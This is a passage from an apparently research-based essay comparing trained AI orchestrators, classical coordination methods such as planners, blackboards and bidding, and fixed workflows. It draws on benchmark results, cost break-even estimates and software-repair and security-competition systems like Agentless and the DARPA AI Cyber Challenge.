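Choosing well among the models may not take much general ability. A simple linear classifier could identify with 100% accuracy which of the four benchmarks a question came from, using only the small model's internal state. Much of the orchestrator's work may therefore be recognising the type of question and picking a model that did well on that type in training. This is closer to Drexler's near-neighbour search than to planning. It doesn't explain all of the system's performance, however, because raising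 the limit from two turns to six improved the LiveCodeBench score from 82.3% to 86.3%.

TRINITY's coordinator is also less general than Orchestrator-8B. Its head has one output for each of the seven models, so adding an eighth would mean changing and retraining the head, whereas Orchestrator-8B needs only a description of the new model.

*Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor* (Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues, 2025) comes from the same company and uses the same seven models. Its orchestrator, the Conductor, has 7 billion parameters. For each question, it produces a plan of up to five steps. Each step names a model, gives it instructions that the Conductor has written, and specifies which earlier answers it can see. Training used 960 problems and two GPUs. The Conductor averaged 77.3 on seven benchmarks, compared with 74.8 for GPT-5 alone.

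Several further experiments help locate the source of the gain:

- On three of the benchmarks, GPT-5 alone averaged 68.6. The Conductor averaged 69.8 when every step went to GPT-5 and 72.9 when it could use all seven models. Most of the gain therefore came from combining models with different strengths.
- Nielsen and colleagues retrained the Conductor without the ability to write instructions, so that every model was simply told to solve the question. In a setting with shorter answers, its LiveCodeBench score fell from 64.3 to 58.6. On the other three benchmarks in this test, which have much simpler instructions, it lost less than a point.
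- A version with 3 billion parameters learned to choose the same models as the 7-billion one but scored lower on LiveCodeBench. Nielsen and colleagues attribute the difference to less skilful instructions.

Choosing a model seems to require less language ability than telling it what to do. This difference matters for narrow tools because they usually need exact inputs.

The gains in both studies are probably larger than a typical developer would see. Xu and colleagues searched for a combination of models and benchmarks in which no single model was best at everything, because coordination helps most in that case. Nielsen and colleagues used the same models and drew their training problems from the same four benchmarks.

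Both studies also found that strong models delegate badly without training for it. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 53.8 in place of TRINITY's trained orchestrator, which averaged 70.4. On four benchmarks, GPT-5 averaged 60.0 in the Conductor's place when it could delegate to all seven models, and 70.0 when it could use only the best three. The trained Conductor averaged 75.6, and GPT-5 working alone averaged 72.2. One of GPT-5's mistakes was having a weaker model do the final check, which often spoiled the answer's format.

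The untrained models mostly lacked information about their tools. GPT-5, for example, had no information about its own relative weakness on one of the programming benchmarks. Training supplies this information through trial and error, but a developer could put some of it in the tool descriptions. Newer models may also delegate better. All these results come from 2025 models, and in more recent BrowseComp and Terminal-Bench results, strong models score higher with subagents.

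### Small models at both ends

The small orchestrators described so far could call much stronger models. In *E3-ORCH*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested one that could not. Their orchestrator is a version of Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters. It sets a milestone, breaks it into steps, assigns each step to an "executor", and uses the results to set the next milestone. The executors are language-model agents that can search the web, run code and use other tools. In the basic set-up, both executors use the model that the orchestrator was trained from, and they differ only in how much text they can take in.

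During training, Liu and colleagues returned to a point in an attempt, had the orchestrator make a different decision there, and compared the outcomes. This gives a better estimate of each decision's value than a single score for the whole attempt. They trained only the orchestrator and left the executors unchanged.

The table includes GAIA, a test of real-world questions for AI assistants; ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores; and WebShop, a simulated online shop.

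| System | HLE | GAIA | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One 7B agent | 1.5 | 3.1 | 31.2 | 19.5 |
| 3B orchestrator, 7B executors | 5.1 | 15.2 | 66.7 | 58.0 |
| 7B orchestrator, 7B executors | 7.8 | 20.5 | 70.2 | 62.7 |
| One GPT-5-mini agent | 16.8 | 29.1 | 87.1 | 77.2 |
| 7B orchestrator, GPT-5-mini executors | 26.2 | 45.7 | 95.1 | 89.4 |

(B stands for billions of parameters.)

Improving the executors had a much larger effect than improving the orchestrator. On HLE, replacing the 7B executors with GPT-5-mini added 18.4 points, while replacing the 3B orchestrator with the 7B one added 2.7. But going from a 3B to a 7B model is a much smaller upgrade than going from a 7B model to GPT-5-mini. A fairer comparison would use GPT-5-mini as the orchestrator of the 7B executors.

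The same results count against the idea that coordination only moves general ability from one part of a system to another. The trained orchestrator raised the ALFWorld score from 31.2 to 70.2, although no model in the system was larger than 7 billion parameters except a 32B model that answers questions about images. Some of this gain came from practice, since the training data included tasks from ALFWorld and WebShop. But the score also rose from 3.1 to 20.5 on GAIA, which was not in the training data. Dividing up a task well can therefore add ability that no single part had. However, the coordinated 7B models still did worse than a single GPT-5-mini agent on all four benchmarks.

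Part of the gain comes from the orchestrator's ability to revise its plan. When Liu and colleagues made it plan the whole task at the start, scores fell by 3.9 to 6.0 points, depending on the type of task, and token costs rose by 27% to 85%. The orchestrator could also use a new executor without retraining. Adding a 14B model to the set of executors raised the GAIA score from 20.5 to 23.1.

### Does any of these orchestrators run only narrow tools?

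None of the four trained orchestrators was tested with narrow tools alone. TRINITY and the Conductor call only language models. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that TRINITY can plan to use tools but cannot yet act on those plans. Nielsen and colleagues, who built the Conductor, describe workers other than language models as "unexplored" and suggest protein-structure prediction as one possibility. E3-Orch reaches its tools through language-model executors, and Orchestrator-8B could always call general models.

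This gap matters because a general model can work with much less exact input than a narrow tool. An orchestrator can give GPT-5 a whole exam question to solve, and GPT-5 will work out what is needed. The port's weather model can't do that, so the orchestrator would have to work out the exact inputs itself. HLE is therefore a poor measure of how well an orchestrator runs narrow tools, since the orchestrator can do well on it by finding a model that knows the answer.

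The closest test in these studies is τ²-Bench with only the basic tools. The orchestrator has to call specific functions with the right inputs, and it has no other language model to consult. (Even this set isn't entirely narrow, because it includes a code interpreter, which Stein would class as general-purpose.) With the tools fixed, the scores vary enormously:

| Orchestrator | τ²-Bench, basic tools |
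|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 17.6 |
| Llama-Nemotron-49B | 23.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 40.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 46.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 52.9 |
| GPT-5 | 77.7 |

When the tools can't interpret a vague request, the choice of orchestrator changes the score by 60 points. Size is a poor predictor of performance, since Qwen3-8B scored more than twice as high as a model nearly nine times larger. This is a problem for rules that identify general models by the computing power used to train them.

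The most informative missing experiment would run Orchestrator-8B on τ²-Bench with only the basic tools. A score near Qwen3-8B's 40.7 would mean training mainly taught Orchestrator-8B when to call a stronger model. If it instead scored near GPT-5's 77.7, that would show that an 8-billion-parameter model can have enough general ability to run a set of mostly narrow tools.

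## What can coordinate tools without a language model at run time?

If the port removes the language model from its system, the simplest replacement is a person who chooses each step. In many control rooms, each tool shows its results on a shared display, and a duty officer decides what to run next and copies figures from one tool to another. The officer can deal with surprises but is slower than software, and the port needs a qualified officer on every shift.

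In a fixed workflow, code chooses the next step based on the data so far. The port's program might call the weather model every six hours and call the ship tracker only when the forecast gusts exceed 35 knots. Such a program can have hundreds of branches, but a programmer has to foresee every one.

Computer scientists have also built coordinators that choose steps at run time without a person or a language model. The main kinds are symbolic planners, blackboard systems, bidding schemes and small learned routers.

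### Planners, blackboards and bids

A symbolic planner searches for a sequence of steps that leads to a stated goal. It relies on a formal description of what each tool needs and produces:

| Tool | Needs | Produces |
|---|---|---|
| Weather model | Place, time window | Gust forecast |
| Deadline calculator | Gust forecast, gust limit | Deadline |
| Ship tracker | Sea area | Positions and speeds |
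| Arrival calculator | Positions and speeds | Arrival times |
| Scheduling optimiser | Arrival times, free berths, deadline | Berthing order |

Suppose the goal is a berthing order. Only the optimiser produces one, and it needs arrival times and a deadline, so the planner looks for tools that produce those. It works backwards until every input comes from the request or a tool. If the ship tracker fails, the planner can search for another source of positions. A language model can't guarantee that every step of a plan will have the inputs it needs, but the planner can, as long as the tool descriptions are correct.

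However, a planner can't interpret "should we close tomorrow?", so somebody has to turn the question into a formal goal. The planner also can't account for anything missing from the descriptions, such as a cargo of medical supplies. *Compiled AI* (Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes LLM+P, a 2023 system that used a language model to translate the request and a classical planner to solve the resulting problem. This keeps the planner's guarantee but puts a language model back into the system.

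Blackboard systems can coordinate tools without a plan. The best-known one is Hearsay-II, a speech recogniser from Carnegie Mellon University, which Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues (1980) describe in *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*. It consisted of independent programs, called knowledge sources, for tasks such as classifying sounds, recognising words and parsing phrases. They shared hypotheses through a database, the blackboard, rather than calling each other. Each hypothesis had a credibility rating and a position in the sentence. Each knowledge source had a condition for when it could contribute, so a new hypothesis from one could trigger several others.

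For example, if Hearsay-II could not distinguish "till" from "tell" or "rings" from "brings", it had four candidate phrases, including "till Bob rings" and "tell Bob brings". Evidence about grammar or sound could then raise the credibility of one. There were usually many more possible actions than the computer had time for. *Focus of Attention in a Distributed-Logic Speech Understanding System* (Hayes-Roth and Lesser, 1976) treats choosing among them as a separate problem. Hearsay-II ran the most promising action first. It interpreted 90% of test sentences correctly with a vocabulary of 1,000 words.

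Researchers reused this design for other problems, such as analysing protein crystals and understanding images. But developers had to adapt it to each new problem by writing new knowledge sources and deciding what kinds of hypothesis the blackboard would hold. Hearsay-II was also less accurate than Harpy, a rival system at Carnegie Mellon that combined its knowledge into a single network before processing any speech.

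In the Contract Net, a scheme that the computer scientist Reid Smith published in 1980, programs bid for tasks, so nobody has to assign tasks to particular tools in advance. A manager program announces a task, along with who may bid, what a bid must contain and when bidding closes. Suitable programs send bids, and the manager awards the task to the best bidder. The winner can split the task and announce the parts in the same way. At the port, two weather models might each submit a bid giving a running time and an expected forecast error.

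Bidding works well when the set of available tools keeps changing. But a programmer still has to specify how to divide the port's question into tasks, and how to weigh speed against accuracy when comparing bids. A weather model that underestimates its errors will also win tasks it shouldn't get.

### Why web services didn't combine themselves

Planners, blackboards and bidding schemes all require tools to describe things in the same terms. If 20 tools each have to send data to the other 19 and no two use the same format, engineers need up to 380 one-way adaptors:

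20 × 19 = 380

With a shared format, each of 20 tools needs one adaptor for sending and one for receiving, or 40 in total. Adding another tool then takes two new adaptors, instead of the 40 needed to connect it directly to every existing tool. The Model Context Protocol similarly reduces the number of adaptors needed for tool calls.

However, a shared format doesn't guarantee a shared meaning. Two tools might both report an "arrival time" in the same format, one for arrival at the pilot station and the other for arrival at the berth. The data would pass between them without an error message, and the schedule would be wrong.

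Researchers ran into this problem in the 2000s, when companies began to publish web services, functions that other companies' software could call over the internet. Researchers hoped that software would find and combine these services automatically, for example to book a flight, a hotel and a car for the same trip. The standard descriptions covered the format of the messages but included little about what a service did. Projects such as OWL-S therefore asked providers to describe each service's inputs, outputs, preconditions and effects in formal logic, using terms from a shared vocabulary. A planner could then chain the services together.

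The approach worked in demonstrations but stalled in practice because every service needed one of these descriptions. Writing them took specialist skills, and a provider gained little unless many others wrote them too and agreed on the same terms. Meanwhile, any programmer could read a service's ordinary documentation and write the connection by hand. A language model can now read that documentation too, as Hsieh and colleagues showed with their renamed cloud commands. This may be the main thing language models have added to coordination, because planning methods already existed but needed descriptions that hardly anyone wanted to write.

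### Small learned routers

A learned router is a small model that uses past requests to predict where to send a new one. *One Supervisor, Many Modalities* (Saini and Bishwas, 2026) summarises two examples. RouteLLM learns from people's preferences between answers to predict whether a request needs a powerful language model or whether a cheaper one will do. FrugalGPT tries cheaper models first and moves on to more capable ones until an answer passes a quality threshold.

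A router could also send photographs to an object detector and recordings to a transcription model. But it only picks a destination, so it doesn't calculate arrival times or divide the port's question into a forecast, a search for ships and a schedule. Routers of this kind usually need retraining when the set of destinations changes, as TRINITY's coordinator does.

Saini and Bishwas's earlier system routed requests through hand-written decision trees. It failed when a request matched none of the expected patterns, and the user had to reword the request. In their newer design, a central supervisor reads descriptions of the tools and builds a route for each request. On 2,847 requests, this design cost 67% less than a hand-written hierarchy at about the same accuracy. It relies on small language models to handle images, sound and documents, so the general component is smaller but still present.

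Their work also gives a reason to use narrow tools for perception, however a system coordinates them. A specialised object detector took 180 milliseconds per video frame, compared with 2.4 seconds for a language model that can process images. If the port checked 600 frames from a harbour camera one after another, the detector would take under two minutes and the language model would take 24 minutes.

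### Workflows that a model writes in advance

A general model can also write a workflow at design time and have no role when the workflow runs. The port could ask a model to write its storm program, have engineers test it on past storms, and then run it without a model.

Trooskens and colleagues tested this approach on 400 tasks that required choosing a function and filling in its parameters. Writing the code took 9,600 tokens, while calling the model directly took 552 tokens per transaction, so the code used fewer tokens overall after about 17 transactions. The code worked on 96% of the tasks, and automatic checks caught the other 4% before deployment.

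Invoices were much harder. Pattern-matching rules without a language model extracted only 20.3% of key fields correctly, because the layouts varied and the scans were poor. When the fixed workflow coordinated the task and used a language model only as a tool to read the fields, accuracy rose to 80.0%, the same as when the model handled the whole task.

In *Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows for Cheaper and Faster Execution* (García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues, 2026), an agent used simulated phone apps to move alarms, follow musicians and delete old songs. A second agent read the records of its successful runs and wrote a workflow for each kind of task. The workflows succeeded on all 30 new cases, and the original agent succeeded on 29. The median workflow run cost 98 times less than the median agent run.

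Two of the three workflows still called a small decision model, which could only choose from a list of permitted answers, such as "earlier" or "later". Replacing this model with a large language model raised the cost about sevenfold and didn't change the success rate. Nearly all the saving therefore came from removing the agent's repeated calls.

The examples used to build these workflows limited their flexibility. With one example, the alarm workflow solved four of ten new cases and the song workflow solved two, because the second agent had treated details of the example as fixed. With three examples, both solved all ten. But every instruction in the test had also appeared in the full set of examples, with different users and data. The experiment therefore measures how well a workflow handles new data, but provides little evidence about unforeseen requests.

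*Agentic Compilation* (2026) applies the same idea to websites, with a model writing a workflow that a simple engine runs. A compromise is to remove only some of the model's decisions. AgentPRO (Ren and Wang, 2026) merges model calls where it can, checks its assumptions at run time and has a fallback path if one fails. It used 41.85% fewer tokens on 115 tasks that the original agent had solved, but failed five of them.

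The best evidence from everyday use comes from Microsoft's Azure cloud, where a system described in *Progressive Crystallization* (Malik, 2026) resolves tens of thousands of network incidents a month. An agent investigates each new kind of incident. Once a procedure has succeeded at least ten times, with the same sequence of actions in at least 90% of runs, the system can turn it into a hybrid workflow that uses a language model only to interpret or classify information. After at least 50 more successful runs, consistent classifications and a human review, the system can remove the model altogether.

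After eight months, workflows without a language model handled about 45% of runs, hybrid ones about 30% and agents about 25%. The cost per incident fell by more than 70%. This isn't a controlled comparison, but the figure is plausible. Malik puts the usual cost at 1,000 to 5,000 tokens for a hybrid run and 10,000 to 50,000 for an agent run. At the midpoints of those ranges, the average falls from 30,000 tokens to 8,400, or by 72%:

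0.45 × 0 + 0.30 × 3,000 + 0.25 × 30,000 = 8,400

By the same estimate, agents handle a quarter of the runs but use almost 90% of the remaining tokens. Azure has therefore confined most of its use of general models to unfamiliar incidents, though it also needs them when something familiar changes. For example, a firmware update once broke one of the fixed workflows by changing a command's output. The system went back to a hybrid version, in which a language model could read the new format, and restored a fully fixed workflow after a series of successful runs.

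### AgentOrch: planning everything in advance

In *AgentOrch*, published in October, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested how much accuracy a system loses when a model has to specify every step before the work starts. They used 650 real business procedures from Workato, a company that sells workflow automation and employs six of the nine researchers. Each procedure came with several sets of inputs and conditions, making 3,220 cases in total. Some cases included a tool failure or took a different branch of the procedure.

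In the "global" condition, a model read the task and the descriptions of 64 tools and wrote one complete workflow, which then ran on every case without further model calls. In the "step-by-step" condition, the model handled each case in an ordinary orchestrator's loop. Both conditions used the same simulated business software.

The main score, orchestration accuracy, is the average of two scores. One measures whether the run used the right tools, order, arguments and branches, and the other whether it made the right changes to the data. Final accuracy ignores the steps the run took and counts a case as passed only if all the changes and the final output are correct.

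| Model | Orchestration: global | Orchestration: step by step | Gap | Final: global | Final: step by step | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10.1 | 50.8 | 40.7 | 4.3 | 30.1 | 25.7 |
| GPT-4o | 28.1 | 50.1 | 22.0 | 10.3 | 29.1 | 18.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 46.4 | 63.5 | 17.1 | 23.5 | 47.1 | 23.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 with reasoning | 59.9 | 68.4 | 8.5 | 32.3 | 55.3 | 23.0 |

Step-by-step interaction was more accurate for every model. Liu, Huang and colleagues emphasise that the gap in orchestration accuracy has shrunk by about 79%, from 40.7 points to 8.5. But the gap in final accuracy has barely changed, from 25.7 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 23.0 for Claude Opus 5 with reasoning. The final accuracy gap matters more to a company that cares whether the job was done correctly.

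Early models often failed to write a workflow that ran. GPT-3.5 Turbo produced no scoreable run in 75% of cases, compared with 6% for Claude Opus 5 with reasoning. The failures in that 6% can explain only a small part of Claude Opus 5's 23-point gap, so most of the gap must come from workflows that ran but gave a wrong result.

The gap also grows with the length of the task. Across 31 models, it averaged 26.3 points for procedures with one or two tool calls and 38.3 points for those with six or more. Step-by-step scores stayed about the same, while global scores fell from 18.8 to 8.3. Giving six models the actual inputs before they wrote their workflows, as the step-by-step model had before it started, made almost no difference on average, so access to the inputs probably explains little of the gap.

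Three changes improved the global workflows:

- **Building in stages.** Six models wrote a workflow piece by piece, with an automatic check after each addition. This raised orchestration accuracy by 10.0 points on average, although one small model did worse.
- **Replanning after a trial.** Eight models saw how their workflow had run and rewrote it, up to three times. Accuracy rose by 6.2 points on average, and by 6.1 points on cases that the models had not seen during the revisions. In the three models that the researchers analysed further, 93% of the gain came from repairing workflows that had been invalid. Showing these models the validation errors, without running anything, achieved about three-quarters of the gain.
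- **Training.** Five models trained on 3,000 other Workato procedures, which raised accuracy by 12.2 points on average. The best of them, Qwen3.8-27B, went from 28.6 to 42.0, still well below the 53.3 it had scored step by step without this training.

A fixed workflow can handle every procedure in the experiment, because the answer key comes from workflows that already existed in Workato's software. The models had difficulty writing a correct workflow with little or no testing, whereas a real company would test it for longer and have an engineer correct it. The experiment therefore doesn't show that fixed workflows are inherently less accurate. But the benchmark includes only procedures that someone could specify in advance, which is the most favourable setting for a fixed workflow.

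Writing a workflow in advance takes fewer output tokens than calling the model at each step if the workflow runs at least four times. Claude Opus 5 with reasoning wrote about 1,400 tokens for each complete workflow and about 400 for each step-by-step run. The total saving is probably larger, because these figures leave out input tokens.

### When does a fixed workflow pay for itself?

Most of the cost of a business workflow is likely to be people's time. As an illustration, suppose a workflow costs $20,000 to design, build and test. Compared with an orchestrator, each run saves $0.50 in running costs. It also avoids $1.00 of expected error cost, for instance by preventing one $50 mistake in every 50 runs. Then:

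```
runs to break even = cost to build / (running cost saved + error cost avoided)
                   = $20,000 / ($0.50 + $1.00)
                   = about 13,300
```

García-Carrasco and colleagues use the same formula without the error term, and calculate that a workflow breaks even after 31 to 50 runs. But they put the cost of building each workflow at 6 to 13 cents, counting only the model fees for the examples and for writing the workflow. Their average saving was about a quarter of a cent per run. At that rate, a $20,000 workflow would need about 7.6 million runs to break even.

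A saving of $0.50 is more realistic for long tasks. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured the tokens eight models used to fix software bugs. Each task took about 3,500 times as many tokens as a single-turn reasoning problem. Most were input tokens, because an agent rereads its growing context at every step. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, the agent reads 55,000 tokens over ten steps and 210,000 over 20. Providers charge less for text that a model has already processed, but input still made up most of the cost.

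Cost also depends on the choice of model. On the same tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 used an average of over 1.5 million more tokens than GPT-5, which would add about $0.50 per task at an illustrative price of 33 cents per million tokens.

A company should measure these costs over several runs before it decides. Bai and colleagues found that the most expensive of four runs typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and occasionally 30 times as much. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) found a smaller typical spread of 1.34-fold when identical tasks were repeated. Asking the model for an estimate doesn't help much, since all eight models in Bai and colleagues' study underestimated their token use.

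The break-even point is very sensitive to changes in the tools and to requests that the workflow's designers didn't foresee. All the figures below are illustrative:

| Situation | Net saving per request | Requests to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Original assumptions | $1.50 | 13,300 |
| Tool changes cost $1,000 a month to fix, at 1,000 requests a month | $0.50 | 40,000 |
| 20% of requests are unforeseen, and all of them go to an orchestrator | $1.20 | 16,700 |
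| As above, but the workflow wrongly handles a quarter of the unforeseen requests, at an extra cost of $20 each | $0.20 | 100,000 |
| The workflow adds $0.40 of error cost per run instead of avoiding $1.00 | $0.10 | 200,000 |
| A model does most of the building, which cuts the cost to $2,000 | $1.50 | 1,300 |

Unforeseen requests do little harm if the workflow recognises them and passes them on. But if it misses even 5% of all requests, most of the saving disappears. When the tools change often, the number of requests matters even more. At 600 requests a month, the workflow would save $900 and cost $1,000 to maintain, so it would never pay for itself.

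The error term is the hardest to estimate, and it can be positive or negative. The AgentOrch results suggest that a workflow used just as a model wrote it will make more mistakes than an orchestrator. But the workflows of García-Carrasco and colleagues, which an agent had tested and repaired, did about as well as the original agent. The cost of building workflows may also fall as general models get better at writing them, which would make it cheaper to do without a model at run time.

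A system like Azure's could reach 13,300 runs within a month. A port with 20 storms a year would take more than 600 years, so saving on model fees would not justify building a workflow there, but preventing expensive mistakes could. If the workflow prevented one $500,000 mistake in every 100 storms, it would save an average of $5,000 per storm and pay for itself after four storms.

### What firms deploy

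Firms that build agents often choose the steps in advance. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed people responsible for 86 systems in use or on trial. In 16 of the 20 case studies, developers had defined the sequence of tasks beforehand. Of the surveyed systems, 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% for fewer than five.

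The teams said they chose this design mainly for control and reliability. Several considered model fees negligible compared with the salaries of the doctors or engineers whose time the systems saved. Of the terms in the break-even formula, they cared more about the cost of errors than the cost of tokens.

These workflows still use general models. One health insurance system always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks, but an agent decides how to carry out each task. Seventeen of the 20 teams used proprietary models, and most of the models they named were among the strongest then available.

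The survey can't show how many firms manage without a language model at all, because Pan and colleagues recruited only people who build agents, and found many of them through their own professional networks. The data end in November 2025, and models have since become much better at long tasks, so firms may now allow them more steps.

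## Do fixed pipelines still compete with general agents in software and security?

Most of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed fix the order of steps in advance and use a general model to do the work within each step. Researchers have compared this design with agents most directly in software repair. Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Agentless*, asked whether a language model needs to choose its own steps to fix bugs. Their system, also called Agentless, always locates the fault, writes repairs and then tests them.

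They tested it on SWE-bench Lite, which has 300 problems from real Python projects. The system gets the project's code and a description of the problem, and has to produce a patch, a code change that solves the problem.

### Inside Agentless

The language model was GPT-4o, and it had work to do at every stage:

| Stage | Ordinary code | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Locate | Lists the project's files, and reduces the suspicious ones to an outline of their classes and functions | Names the likeliest files, then the relevant functions, then the places to edit |
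| Repair | Extracts each place to edit, with ten lines on either side | Writes 40 candidate patches |
| Validate | Runs the tests, discards patches that fail and counts votes for the rest | Writes tests that should reproduce the bug, and identifies existing tests that a correct fix might break |

An embedding model, which measures how similar two texts are, also helps find the files. At the end, the code chooses a patch by vote. Suppose, for example, that 25 of the 40 patches break no existing tests, and 12 of those also pass the new test. The code removes comments and spacing from the 12 and submits the most common version.

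Agentless solved 96 of the 300 problems at an average cost of $0.70 each. Several open-source agents had results with the same model:

| System, all with GPT-4o | Solved | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Agentless | 32.0% | $0.70 |
| AutoCodeRover-v2 | 30.7% | not reported |
| Moatless | 24.7% | $0.14 |
| SWE-agent | 18.3% | $2.53 |

Comparing Agentless with agents is close to a test of removing the orchestrator, because Agentless keeps the general model and removes only its control over the steps. Agentless solved just four more problems than AutoCodeRover-v2, so it matched the open-source agents more than it beat them. The best commercial system solved 43.0%. But SWE-agent used more than six times as many tokens as Agentless and solved far fewer problems. The fixed sequence gave the model fewer chances to go wrong. Xia and colleagues argue that agents of the time often chose poor actions,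 could not filter out misleading feedback, and carried an early mistake through 30 or 40 turns.

The sequence itself also contributed a lot. A simpler system that retrieved the most relevant files and had GPT-4 write a patch directly solved 2.7% of the problems. GPT-4 is older than GPT-4o, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of 29 points.

The tests that the model wrote were the weakest part of Agentless. For 213 problems, Agentless produced a test that appeared to reproduce the bug. When Xia and colleagues applied the human developers' correct fix, only 94 of those tests passed, so more than half would have rejected a correct patch. If no patch passes the new test, Agentless ignores that test and relies on the existing ones, but it never checks whether it looked in the wrong file.

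### What happened as models improved

OpenAI adopted Agentless, a fixed pipeline, as its standard way to demonstrate the coding ability of GPT-4o and o1. Fixed pipelines and general agents were still about equal in late 2024. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Agentless solved 50.8% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-checked problems. Anthropic's agent, a plain loop with a command line and a file editor, solved 49.0% with the same model.

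Simple loops then moved ahead. In mid-2025 mini-SWE-agent, a loop of about 100 lines of code whose only tool is a command line, solved about 65% of tasks with Claude Sonnet 4. That model was newer than the one used with Agentless, so the 14-point difference doesn't measure the value of the loop alone. A fair comparison would run both designs with the same current model and the same budget.

Loops should gain more from better models than fixed pipelines do. *PatchPilot* (2025) points out that Agentless can't refine its diagnosis or its patches when the candidates fail validation, whereas a model in a loop can try something else. This ability was of limited use when models handled feedback badly, but became more valuable as they improved. The AgentOrch results on business procedures are consistent with this, since step-by-step work was still more accurate there with Claude Opus 5.

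Fixed pipelines are also less suited to newer coding benchmarks. Terminal-Bench 2.1, on which a single agent scored nearly 89%, covers a wide range of command-line tasks, and many of them have no fault to locate. Someone would have to write a different pipeline for each kind of task.

Agentless now has another use, in training models. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which describes a family of Nvidia models, uses a simplified version for SWE-bench Verified. This version drops the gradual narrowing from file to function to line, so that the model can use more of its reasoning on the repair. Because the steps are fixed, reinforcement learning can focus on one skill, writing the patch. This is useful in training even if the finished model later works in a loop.

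### Two security competitions

The Cyber Grand Challenge, run from 2014 to 2016 by DARPA, the US defence research agency, provides a security baseline from before language models. *ATLANTIS* (2025) describes the entrants as fully autonomous systems that detected, exploited and patched flaws in simplified programs. Their main techniques were fuzzing, which runs a program on many varied inputs until one makes it fail, and symbolic execution, which works out mathematically what input would lead the program down a given path. Software could therefore find and fix flaws without a person or a general model in charge, at least in a purpose-built test bed.

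DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, moved to real open-source software and gave the teams access to language models. In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) analysed the code and logs of all seven finalists. The final lasted about 143 hours, and its scored projects contained 63 known flaws, most of which the organisers had written so that no model could have seen them in training. Each team had $85,000 for computing and $50,000 for language models, and no team spent all of either. Teams could not intervene after deploying their systems (*PatchIsland*, 2026).

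A system earned one or two points for an input that triggered a flaw and three to six for a patch. It could gain up to seven more for correctly linking its findings about the same flaw, or lose up to seven for a wrong link.

| Team and system | Score | Design |
|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta, Atlantis | 392.8 | Several independent bug finders that share inputs, and eight different patching agents |
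| Trail of Bits, Buttercup | 219.4 | Fixed workflows, with language models only where older tools fall short |
| Theori, RoboDuck | 210.7 | Language-model agents with as much autonomy as possible, working from a list of suspected flaws |
| Fuzzing Brain, FuzzingBrain | 153.7 | 23 strategies for using language models, each in its own script |
| Shellphish, Artiphishell | 135.9 | 53 components that a custom platform starts when needed |
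| 42-b3yond-6ug, BugBuster | 105.0 | Mostly conventional fuzzing and program analysis, with language models in minor roles when finding bugs |
| Lacrosse, Lacrosse | 9.6 | A conventional task distributor that coordinates fuzzers and several language models |

Ordinary code ran fuzzers in parallel, removed duplicate findings and made most of the decisions about scheduling and submission. RoboDuck's code, for example, waited at least 45 minutes before submitting any patch for a flaw it hadn't triggered, and also checked how often its earlier patches had succeeded.

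Conventional analysis tools searched for crashes, flagged suspicious code and checked whether a patch stopped the crash. Language models did the work that required understanding the code. They wrote patches in all seven systems. In six, they also wrote small programs that generated inputs for the fuzzers, and in five they helped find suspicious code.

Like Agentless, the systems diagnosed a flaw, wrote a patch and validated it, but they repeated these steps when a patch failed. The language model could search the project's code as it chose during this process. The systems therefore had orchestrators, but most confined them to a subtask such as repairing one flaw.

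### Why the scores don't settle which design is best

Buttercup, which used fixed workflows and mid-priced models, finished 8.7 points ahead of RoboDuck, the most agentic system. But RoboDuck would have come second if it had not lost 16.3 points for inaccurate submissions. Both systems stopped scoring partway through the final, most likely because Wireshark, a network analyser, took up about a terabyte of disk space once compiled.

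Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap between the teams to this kind of instability. Lacrosse's central scheduler ran out of memory and never recovered. BugBuster lost most of its patch points because of a submission bug. Even Atlantis silently failed on every challenge from one Java project.

Spending on language models followed almost the same order as the final scores, with only Theori and Fuzzing Brain swapping places. Some of that spending may be a result of staying online, since a system that crashes on the second day stops using them, so the ranking doesn't establish that using language models more leads to higher scores.

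Many of these failures were in the parts that ordinary code controlled. Atlantis allowed 30 minutes for each flaw. In one case, building Wireshark took most of that time, so the system missed a patch that one of its agents could write. Other systems broke because a project had an unusual fuzzing setup. A general orchestrator might have detected a full disk or extended a deadline, but no team tried using language models to make the pipeline itself more robust.

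### Taking the language model out

Zhang and colleagues also ran fuzzing without a language model on the same flaws. They gave it 16 processor cores and up to six hours for each entry point into the software, and repeated the experiment three times.

| Flaws | Total | Found by plain fuzzing | Found only by the finalists | Found by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In C | 40 | 30 | 8 | 2 |
| In Java | 23 | 4 | 14 | 5 |
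| All | 63 | 34 | 22 | 7 |

This comes closest to testing what happens when the general model is removed, and plain fuzzing still found 54% of the flaws. That figure overstates what fuzzing would find unaided, because Zhang and colleagues pointed the fuzzer only at entry points known to lead to a flaw. However, a team without language models would have built something better than plain fuzzing, so the figure also understates what such a team could find.

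BugBuster comes close to being such a system. It found bugs mainly with conventional methods, though it used language models to generate some of the fuzzer's inputs. It earned 70.1 points for triggering flaws, second to Atlantis with 79.6.

Language models probably contributed a lot to the finalists' 22 extra finds. Buttercup, RoboDuck and FuzzingBrain used little more than basic fuzzing and language models, and each found several flaws that fuzzing alone had missed. Fifteen of the 22 were in recent changes to the code, where a model could read the change to work out what input would expose the problem. Two teams also had a conventional technique for steering a fuzzer towards particular code, but it found no flaws of this kind that the other teams missed. A language model can also learn a file format by reading the code, whereas random variation is unlikely to produce a valid spreadsheet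 or a correctly compressed file.

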